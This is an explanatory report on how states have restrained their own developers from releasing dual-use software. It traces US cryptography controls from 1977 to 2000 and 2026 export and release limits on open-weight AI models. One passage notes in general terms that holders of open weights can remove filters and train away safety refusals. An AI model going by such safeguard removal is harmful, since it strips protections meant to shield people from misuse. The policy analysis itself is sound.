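# When governments restrain their own firms from releasing powerful open software

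## What it means for a state to restrain its own developers

Governments usually try to help their software firms sell abroad, but they have occasionally tried to stop their own programmers and companies from publishing or exporting code they considered dangerous. American officials did this with encryption, which keeps messages secret, from the 1970s to 2000. They later did it with hacking tools, design files for 3D-printed guns, and a program that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. In 2026, officials in both the United States and China did the same with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models.

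A *domestic restraint* is any act by a state that limits what its own developers may publish, release or export. For AI, the most important kind is a *release cap*, a rule that bans developers from openly releasing models above a stated limit or requires them to get permission first. Most of the evidence on whether such a rule could work comes from ordinary software, which AI models only partly resemble.

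### Source code and weights

Programmers write software as source code, text that other programmers can read and change. Publishing it means putting that text on the internet, where a copy costs almost nothing.

An AI model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's answers. The weights determine how much importance the model gives to different parts of its input, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy. Unlike source code, weights are almost meaningless to a human reader, but anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

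A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet (a *hosted model*), or it can let anyone download the weights (an *open-weight model*). *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026. People often call such models "open source", but most developers don't release the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

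One determined person can write an important program, but weights cost far more to make than most source code. The leading AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts guided. A state that wants to restrain the makers of the strongest models therefore has only a handful of companies to deal with. That advantage may shrink because distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, takes much less computing power. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warned in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese firms to within a few months of the US frontier.

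Almost any computer can run an encryption program, but the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of equipment to run at full capacity (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Other open models are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The largest weights are therefore of little use to a lone criminal unless he can rent the machines, but very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

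Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer of a hosted model can add filters that users cannot reach. But someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that removing harmful material from the training data can work ten times better against this kind of tampering than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. Before OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. Yet *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological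 know-how. How alarming a release looks depends partly on whether officials compare it with a fixed threshold or with what already exists.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer that regrets an open release can delete the files from its own site, and hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete theirs. This deters many casual users, but people who have already downloaded copies can still keep, run and repost them. In 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a model that Mistral AI released over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users' computers pass files directly to one another, so there is no central site to close.

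A developer cannot repair every copy of the open software it has released, because a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. By contrast, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from all users at once. When the US government intervened in June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its newest models for every customer on the same day.

A government has to restrain an open release before it happens, when officials have test results and forecasts but usually no actual harm to cite. If they delay a harmless model by a month, they can still allow its release afterward, but they cannot reverse the release of a dangerous one.

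### One tool, two uses

Much of the software in question is *dual-use*, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military, criminal or intelligence ones. A hospital's technicians can run a vulnerability scanner, a program that searches other software for security flaws, to find and fix weak points in the hospital's network. A gang that wants to extort money from the hospital can run the same scanner to find a way in. Because both use the same code, a ban on the scanner would also take it away from the technicians. Officials who want the technicians to keep it must base the rule on something else, such as who receives the tool, which country it goes to or how powerful it is.

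### What domestic restraint is not

People most often confuse restraints on a state's own developers with chip controls. The US rule on selling advanced AI chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets that date beside China's own export proposals of 2026. The US rule binds American companies, which lose sales, but its purpose is to keep foreign buyers from building strong models. It does not restrict what American developers publish. Chips are also physical objects that customs officers can stop at a border.

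Bans on foreign models restrict users. In August 2026 Just Security, a law and policy journal, described several such American proposals, including a ban on Chinese models in government systems and the use of emergency powers against commercial dealings in them. Under any of these, a Chinese developer could still publish its models, and anyone outside the rule's reach could still download them. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic supported chip controls, opposed a ban on open-weight models, and called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Of these policies, only the mandatory tests would restrain domestic developers.

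A company may also choose to keep a model closed. The Chinese internet company Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only as a hosted model, which Webster thinks was most likely for business reasons. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing weights for its top models. Anthropic at first limited Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to organisations it trusted to use it for defence. No official ordered either decision, and Alibaba did not need permission to reverse its own.

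State restraint is harder to distinguish from a company's own decision when an official speaks privately with the company first. Outsiders may never learn of the conversation, so any count of domestic restraints is probably too low.

### The forms of restraint, from weakest to strongest

States have a range of instruments, and they differ in who has to make the first move and who pays if nothing happens.

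| Form | What officials do | What the developer does | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Ask, with no legal order | Complies or refuses | Officials, who must persuade |
| Voluntary review | Offer to test before release | Gives early access if it wishes | Shared: officials test, the developer waits |
| Registration | Keep a record | Files details, then releases | Developer, for the paperwork |
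| Automatic licence | Grant applications almost at once | Applies before exporting | Developer, for paperwork and a short delay |
| Case-by-case licence | Judge each application | Applies, argues its case, waits | Developer, who must win approval |
| Prohibition | Forbid the release or export | Holds the product back | Developer, who must get the rule changed |
| Criminal liability | Prosecute after the act | Defends itself in court | Individuals, who risk prison, though prosecutors must prove guilt |

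An informal request has no legal force, but the officials who make it may hold other powers. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its model GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving each customer's access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came within two weeks of the government's legal order to Anthropic, and OpenAI's managers almost certainly noticed the connection. In September the White House asked both companies to withhold models from British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

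The American voluntary review scheme rests on Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders may not know what companies have agreed to.

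Registration and automatic licensing feel much alike to a developer, who fills in a form and then releases the software, but they differ legally. A developer that only has to register already has the right to release. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, completed a registration of this sort for open release and overseas licensing in October 2026. A developer that needs a licence has no right to export until an official grants one, however quickly that normally happens. Officials can therefore turn an automatic licence into a hurdle by answering more slowly.

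A licence requirement can also restrict more than its wording suggests. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The case-by-case licence requirement therefore worked as a prohibition for as long as the models stayed off.

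China's draft export list of October 2026 would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence to export another 26 (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). An export ban still lets a developer sell at home, but for open weights it is nearly the same as a ban on publication, because people abroad can download any file that is public. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see a tiered policy taking shape in China that would confine the most sensitive models to domestic use, which in practice rules out releasing their weights openly.

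Criminal liability usually backs up the other legal forms of restraint. A wilful breach of US export licensing rules can bring up to 20 years in prison. Individuals face that threat, and it weighs most on academics and hobbyists without a legal department.

### Four questions for every case

An attack, a test result, or an official hearing about a forthcoming paper may have triggered the restraint. If states have only ever acted after visible harm, a cap on AI models that have not yet caused any would be unprecedented.

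Officials often used laws that legislators had written with weapons or machinery in mind, and developers then argued in court that publishing text was something different.

Officials who restrict a release have to decide what the rule covers. They can set a numerical threshold, such as the length of an encryption key or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A threshold is easy to check but goes out of date quickly. They can instead describe a dangerous capability, which stays relevant longer but requires testing. They also have to decide which kinds of access count. The American order of June 2026 covered hosted models. China's draft would control the transfer of the technology itself but not overseas use through websites and apps, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited by ChinaTechNews.

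A court may strike down a government's restraint on its own developers, or officials may drop it because foreign rivals sell the same thing. A rule can also stay in force for years while the software circulates freely, so its survival is weak evidence that it worked.

### The cases by date

- **1977:** An employee of the US National Security Agency warns an engineering society that publishing cryptography research may break export law.
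- **1992:** US officials and software companies agree on quick export approval for products with short encryption keys.
- **1993:** US investigators open a criminal inquiry into Phil Zimmermann, the author of the encryption program PGP.
- **1995:** The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sues the US government over its licence requirement for publishing encryption code.
- **2000:** The US Commerce Department rewrites its export rules for encryption.
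- **May 2013:** The US State Department tells Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take its printed-gun files offline.
- **December 2013:** The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, adds "intrusion software" to its list.
- **September 2021:** Chinese rules on the disclosure of software flaws take effect.
- **August 2022:** The US Treasury imposes sanctions on Tornado Cash, the cryptocurrency mixer.
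- **August 2025:** The European Union's AI Act begins to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models.
- **2 June 2026:** Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary review of advanced AI models in the United States.
- **12 June 2026:** The US Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- **June 2026:** The White House asks OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.
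- **September 2026:** The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from British testers.
- **16 October 2026:** China's commerce and science ministries propose export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.
- **October 2026:** DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration for open release and overseas licensing.

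## Review before publication: cryptography research from 1977

From 1977 until about 1990, US officials tried both compulsory and voluntary review before publication on people outside government who studied cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Under compulsory review, an author who publishes against the officials' decision commits a crime. Voluntary review lets authors decide whether to submit their work and publish it even if the reviewers object.

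### How a secrecy order works

The compulsory version rests on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a fixed number of years, and in exchange the public learns how the invention works. Congress first let the Patent Office withhold patents in 1917, for wartime only, and the 1951 act kept that power alive in peacetime. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations set out the procedure:

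1. An inventor applies for a patent. Examiners with security clearances check every application against the defence agencies' lists of sensitive technologies, and show the agencies any that match.
2. The head of an agency decides whether disclosure would harm national security. If so, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, and it has no power to question the agency's reasons.
3. The inventor gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. In 1980 a wilful breach could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.
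4. The order lapses after a year unless the agency renews it, which it can do indefinitely.
5. An inventor who objects must first petition the Patent Office and can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The inventor can also claim compensation from the agency.

Inventors who objected to a secrecy order rarely got a ruling. Between 1958 and 1980 only three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and each time the Patent Office rescinded the order before the Secretary decided. No court had ever reviewed the grounds for an order. Inventors had filed 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders.

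Most secrecy orders cover work that was already secret. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 orders, 200 of them on applications that arrived with classification markings. Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order.

The Patent Office described essentially the same procedure in the Federal Register (2025). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counted 5,792 orders in force in fiscal 2018, the most since 1993. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* put the current number at 6,543, with only 18 new John Doe orders in fiscal 2025. These orders look legally vulnerable because they silence private citizens in advance, but FAS found no sign in its review of fiscal 2013 that anyone had challenged one in court on free-speech grounds.

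### A letter to the engineers

Until the 1970s governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In November 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a practical system, RSA.

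Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments would adopt codes NSA could not break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already had. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) explains that they also feared for American codes, since some US equipment stayed in service for decades. NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material, but its staff still regarded the technique as classified, according to a declassified NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

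In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that articles on encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's licensing rules for weapons exports, and that their authors and publisher might face prosecution. Several papers on cryptography were due to be presented at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University that October. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for NSA.

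A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own. That seems true of the letter, but less so of its argument. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, NSA's own history, records that staff were looking for a way to stop cryptography from going public, and that Meyer had been pressing the arms-export argument inside the agency.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. Schwartz thought publication was lawful, but warned him that if a court convicted him, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own work, because Stanford might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October 1977 the two students stood on the stage while Hellman read their papers. The letter that had prompted these precautions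 had no legal force, and the government took no action.

### The Davida and Nicolai orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research. A foundation linked to his university applied for a patent in October 1977, and on 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that NSA had requested. The order gave no reason or end date and required him to name everyone who had seen the work. He had no way of knowing, because his department may have sent the technical report to anyone who asked.

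Davida's chancellor protested, newspapers across the country covered the story, and on 15 June Davida received a notice rescinding the order. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA's director the month Meyer wrote his letter, called the order a bureaucratic error, saying a middle manager had requested it for material already in the open literature.

At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his partners received a secrecy order on a voice scrambler for telephones and radios. The device would cost about $100, according to Time. NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, but they refused both. A reader of Schneier's blog post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes a declassified NSA article on the argument inside the agency. Howard Rosenblum, a senior technical official, thought it was too late for secrecy because so many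 similar systems were already public. The staff who ran NSA's operations wanted the order, and Inman sided with them. The Patent Office lifted it on 11 October 1978, after Nicolai had publicly accused NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Inman later told Congress that the dispute had helped to market the scrambler.

Officials lifted the restrictions on both inventors after a public dispute, without a ruling. In both cases, other people already had the ideas that officials were trying to protect.

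Inman also pointed out that the question of an order would not have arisen if Davida had sent his work to a journal instead of seeking a patent. This is the act's largest gap. Today the act also doesn't cover a developer who posts code or model weights without applying for a patent.

### Inman's search for a stronger law

On 11 May 1978 John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sent the president's science adviser an opinion on whether ITAR could lawfully cover cryptography developed by private scientists. He concluded that the licence requirement, as applied to their ideas, was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before it is made, which US courts permit only in rare cases. He thought a narrower review scheme might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards.

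The Justice Department never published the opinion, but a House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980. For almost two years before that, cryptographers had to take seriously a threat that the government's own lawyers thought was unconstitutional. Courts did not rule on whether code counts as speech until the 1990s.

Inman wanted new powers, and his lawyers drafted a bill to create a US Cryptologic Board that could have restricted the spread of sensitive work for up to five years. Violators would have faced up to five years in prison. Congress and President Carter's staff were trying to loosen Pentagon control over trade and research, and the bill did not advance. So Inman took his case to the public, giving the first press interview by any NSA director, to *Science* in October 1978, and the first public speech by one in January 1979.

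He argued that NSA still broke some foreign codes, and that American scholars who published similar work would show its targets how to improve their codes. He accepted limits on any restraint: it should cover only a small core of information, the government should carry the burden of proof, a court should review each decision, and anyone who lost money should get prompt compensation. These terms were far more generous to authors than those of the Invention Secrecy Act.

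The Commerce Department was much less worried about publication in general. In a report to Congress in early 1980, its staff argued that foreigners seldom gain much from a technical paper alone, because they lack the production know-how that companies keep to themselves. The staff also argued that monitoring publications would be expensive and largely useless, and would make scientists timid. Davida opposed any restraint, but he perhaps unintentionally gave the best reason to treat cryptography as an exception when he told the House subcommittee that, with microprocessors, people could turn a theoretical procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. Using finished model weights takes even less know-how.

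### The hydrogen bomb article

Inman told *Science* that he would like the kind of authority officials had under the Atomic Energy Act. Under that law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person works it out alone. Harmon had found no case in which anyone had challenged this on free-speech grounds, but one arose in March 1979.

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance. Morland had pieced the design together from interviews, factory visits and public literature. The government sued, and on 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear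 war.

*United States v. Progressive* was close to the best case for prior restraint the government could have had. It had a specific statute, a subject with extremely high stakes and an identifiable publisher. The injunction lasted less than six months. Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out much the same information in a letter, which a Madison newspaper printed on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* then ran the article, and the appeals court never ruled on whether the injunction had been lawful.

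The judge could bind the magazine but not others who might reach the same idea from the same public sources. An injunction against releasing model weights would be harder to defeat this way, since nobody can reconstruct a file of billions of numbers from interviews and library books. It would no longer serve its purpose once another developer released a model about as capable, though developing one takes far more money than Hansen's letter did.

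### The voluntary scheme of 1981

Inman also went to see his critics. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called a dialogue of the deaf, until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if the admiral were telling the truth. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. It had nine members, among them Davida, Heyman and NSA's chief lawyer, and first met in March 1980.

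None of the members sought a security clearance for the task, so the NSA could not show them evidence of harm. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that publication could sometimes endanger national security. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

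The group recommended that authors send manuscripts to NSA at the same time as they sent them to a journal. NSA would return them promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one.

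By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers. The field produced fewer than 100 a year, so authors seem to have submitted a sizeable share. NSA found a security problem in two, and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. It also helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from one of his patent applications. Hellman, once NSA's best-known opponent, supported the scheme and was among the first to apply for its new research grants.

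When NSF funded Adleman in December 1980, it required him to withhold any result that might need classification for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same clause for Rivest and negotiated softer wording. NSA had also been reading NSF's grant proposals, but it let through the one that funded RSA because, as its historian complained, Rivest had described the project too generally for anyone to spot the threat.

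The voluntary scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. He also said that foreign governments had taken up the new methods more slowly than he had feared, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. NSA had objected to too few papers for the scheme to have contributed much to the delay. The scheme did give the two sides a way to work together without burdening either much.

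### Few, identifiable and willing

Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another. NSA used cryptography every day, so its staff could identify the few papers that mattered.

Only a handful of companies build the largest AI models, so in number, at least, they fit the description better than most sciences do. They also have more reason to cooperate than Hellman did. A tenured professor could ignore NSA without losing much, but a company that needs export licences has to consider its future dealings with the government. The White House's request to OpenAI in June 2026 came so soon after the order to Anthropic that it was voluntary only in a limited sense.

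Model weights are harder to review than papers. An expert can read a paper in an afternoon, but officials need much longer to test a model. A cryptographer could often satisfy NSA by cutting or rewording a passage. The developer of a worrying model would have to retrain it, delay it or offer it only as a hosted service, any of which could be expensive. If officials objected to a third of models, rather than two of 46 papers, companies would probably lose patience quickly.

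The number of developers to review also depends on what officials decide to cover. If they include altered copies of open-weight models, or models made by distillation, they must review far more developers than the few who train leading models from scratch. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI is as easy to identify as an American one, but has no reason to submit its models to the US government.

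NSA was never fully content with its scheme. Its officials worried that someone would publish a "blockbuster" paper, a breakthrough, before they had seen it, and they expected this risk to grow as more people entered the field. No such paper seems to have appeared while the scheme ran. The worry is more serious for open weights, because a single developer who declines to take part can irreversibly release the model that officials most wanted to stop.

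## Drawing a technical line: exportable encryption, 1992 to 2000

NSA's reviewers could read cryptography papers one at a time because there were so few, but they could not review commercial software that way because companies constantly released new versions and sold them to thousands of foreign customers. Officials needed a rule that companies could check their own products against, and in 1992 they settled on one based on the length of the encryption key.

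Key length served as a *technical threshold*, a measurable property that stands in for a danger officials cannot measure directly. NSA cared whether its staff could still read a foreign target's messages. That depends on key length, which anyone can check, but also on how carefully programmers have built the product and on NSA's computing power, which is secret.

### Counting keys

Most encryption programs scramble a message with a secret key, a string of binary digits (bits). An eavesdropper without the key can try possible keys one after another until readable text appears, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

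Public keys, which strangers use to agree on a secret key, need to be much longer than secret keys. An attacker can try to break an RSA key by splitting a large number into the two primes its owner multiplied together, rather than by guessing the key. American officials therefore set a separate limit of 512 bits for public keys in exported products.

### The 40-bit deal

Encryption was on the US Munitions List alongside weapons, and before 1983 companies needed an individual State Department licence for every export of it. The State Department could take as long as it liked, and no court could review its decisions. The Commerce Department kept a separate list for dual-use goods, under which it had to decide within 120 days and applicants could challenge its decisions in court. Software companies wanted their products on the Commerce list.

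In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the government that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used RC2 or RC4 ciphers with 40-bit keys. The fullest account is *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Many outside experts assumed that the NSA would approve only what it could easily break.

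The companies also had to prevent users from altering the encryption or lengthening the keys. The State Department sent each company test data to encrypt and checked the result. Officials usually moved only the finished program to the Commerce list and kept its source code, which is easier to modify, on the munitions list. The developer of an open-weight AI model could not prevent users from modifying it, so a threshold would measure only the released version, and users might later make something more capable from it.

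The limit had exceptions. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and American companies could usually get licences to protect their own foreign offices. But one multinational had trouble protecting a customer-support office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders later copied paper documents and computer files there.

Americans also ended up with weaker encryption, although no law limited what they could use within the country. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a program, so they sold the exportable one to everybody.

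### A spare key for the government

The Clinton administration hoped to make key length matter less through *key escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy of each user's key and hands it over when officials have legal authority. In 1993 it promoted the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed to encrypt telephone calls while giving investigators a built-in way to listen. The NSA kept the chip's cipher secret, so outside experts couldn't examine it properly, and the project had ended by 1996.

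In August 1995 officials offered software companies a similar bargain. They would let programs with keys of up to 64 bits move to the Commerce list if the companies put the keys in escrow. Law enforcement agencies wanted to read criminals' messages, and NSA wanted to read foreign ones. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a product if the US government could obtain its key.

France went further than the United States and restricted domestic use of encryption. Under a 1990 law, people needed the prime minister's authorisation to use encryption that kept messages secret. A 1996 law relaxed this for users who left their keys with an approved third party. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the French could freely use keys of up to 128 bits, and decrees that March put this into effect. The United States was giving up its control over encryption exporters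 at almost the same time.

### The Netscape challenge

Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of an order sent to Netscape's online shop in the exportable 40-bit mode, with a fictitious name and address, and challenged readers to decrypt it.

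Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, searched for the key on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers that he could already use. He found it in eight days, after trying slightly more than half of the possible values. Another team, working from Britain, Australia and Sweden, had found it two hours earlier. Netscape put the cost of the computing at $10,000.

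In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. The computer's maker calculated the cost of breaking one message at $584. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried all 1.1 trillion possible keys in about 15 days.

No one had found a flaw in the cipher. Cryptographers had long known that 40-bit keys were too short, but these demonstrations showed customers how much it cost to break one and when it had been done.

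### The 1996 study

Congress had ordered the National Research Council study in the 1994 defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996). The committee published its report on 30 May 1996. The 13 of its 16 members who had security clearances concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without seeing classified information.

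The committee recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption at home. It thought a ban would be largely unenforceable, since people could download strong programs from abroad, or encrypt a message themselves before passing it through an approved system. On exports, it wanted officials to relax the controls progressively but not abolish them:

- Products with 56-bit keys that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government-approved cipher from the 1970s, should be easy to export.
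- Officials should raise the limit periodically as technology improved.
- Approved foreign companies should be able to buy stronger products if they agreed to hand over readable text in response to lawful requests.
- Officials should presume that they would approve a licence unless they had a good reason to refuse it.

The committee also opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow before anyone had more experience with it, as Tech Monitor reported.

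The committee judged that the export controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, because American companies dominated the software market and few foreign ones sold comparable products. But few Americans used encryption either, so the committee could not tell how much of the delay came from the controls and how much from a lack of interest. It also noted that officials had not significantly changed the rules since 1992, although companies could release several generations of a product in that time.

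The committee chose 56 bits mainly because customers trusted DES, which experts had studied for 20 years without finding a serious flaw. It thought DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only very well-funded and determined organisations could break it. It also calculated that if computers double in speed every 18 months, searching for a key becomes about 1,000 times easier in 15 years, so officials would have to add one bit every 18 months to keep the protection constant.

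### A longer key in exchange for a promise

On 1 October 1996 the administration announced that it would let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop *key recovery*. This was a broader version of escrow that covered any method by which officials could read encrypted text without the user's help.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list on 15 November 1996. In a memorandum that day, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the value of the market to the US economy. Software companies had pressed for the move for years, but it came without one of the Commerce list's main benefits, the requirement that officials normally consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere. Clinton's executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White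 House, 1996), exempted encryption from that requirement and gave the Justice Department a vote on licences.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a Commerce Department rule of 30 December, sets out the detailed terms. A company that wanted to export 56-bit products submitted the product for a single technical review, along with a business plan for developing or marketing key recovery. Every six months officials checked its progress against milestones in the plan and decided whether to renew its permission. Officials had used the threshold to separate safe products from dangerous ones, and now they also used it to get companies to build key recovery products. In return, they allowed exports of stronger encryption that they still described as a threat to national security.

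On the day of the announcement, Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, warned that the plan "smacks of the government trying to control the marketplace". He reminded the Senate of this warning two years later in *Administration's Updated Encryption Policy* (Leahy, 1998).

### The DES machine

US officials maintained that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, set out to disprove this by building a computer with custom chips that did nothing but test DES keys. The project took less than a year and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found the key to a test message in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. It had searched about a quarter of the 72 quadrillion possible keys, and could have tested all of them in nine and a half days.

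EFF's machine cost three times as much as the MIT student's computer and tested keys about 100,000 times as fast. Over the two and a half years between the machines, the steady doubling of computing power that the National Research Council assumed, combined with the larger budget, would have produced only a tenfold gain. Although the comparison is rough because the machines attacked different ciphers, most of the improvement came from chips designed for a single task. The committee had expected DES to resist all but the best-funded attackers until about 2006, but EFF, a small non-profit, broke it two years after that forecast.

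### From 56 bits to no limit

On 16 September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, Vice President Al Gore announced a looser policy. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped the requirement for key-recovery plans on 56-bit products. It also allowed companies to sell encryption of unlimited strength to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in 45 countries, and to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

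The DES machine strengthened the critics' case, but it can't have been the only cause. Officials had been holding intensive talks with industry since March 1998, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

Meanwhile, American diplomats were asking other countries to limit key lengths too. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that coordinate export controls, agreed to stop controlling products with keys of 56 bits or fewer. They set the limit for mass-market products at 64 bits. This tightened the rules for mass-market encryption software, because members could previously allow exports of such software with keys of any length.

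In fiscal 1999 American officials processed 1,749 applications for licences to export encryption. They approved 1,517, denied only 20 and returned the other 212 without a decision. These figures don't show how many companies had weakened a product before applying or had decided not to export it.

On 16 September 1999 the administration proposed to drop nearly all the remaining limits on key length. CIOL's *Clinton does dramatic about-face on encryption exports* reports that Attorney General Janet Reno strongly opposed the change. Most observers saw the proposal as a large concession to technology companies that would also help Gore's presidential campaign. Two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, were also challenging the controls in court.

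The Commerce Department put the change into effect in January 2000. Under the rule (text posted by EFF, 2000), officials still conducted a technical review of each product before sale, required reports after export, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. They concentrated on who was buying and stopped trying to find a key length that was safe to export. The 64-bit limit on mass-market products lasted until June 2002, when the department revised its rules again (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations*, 2002).

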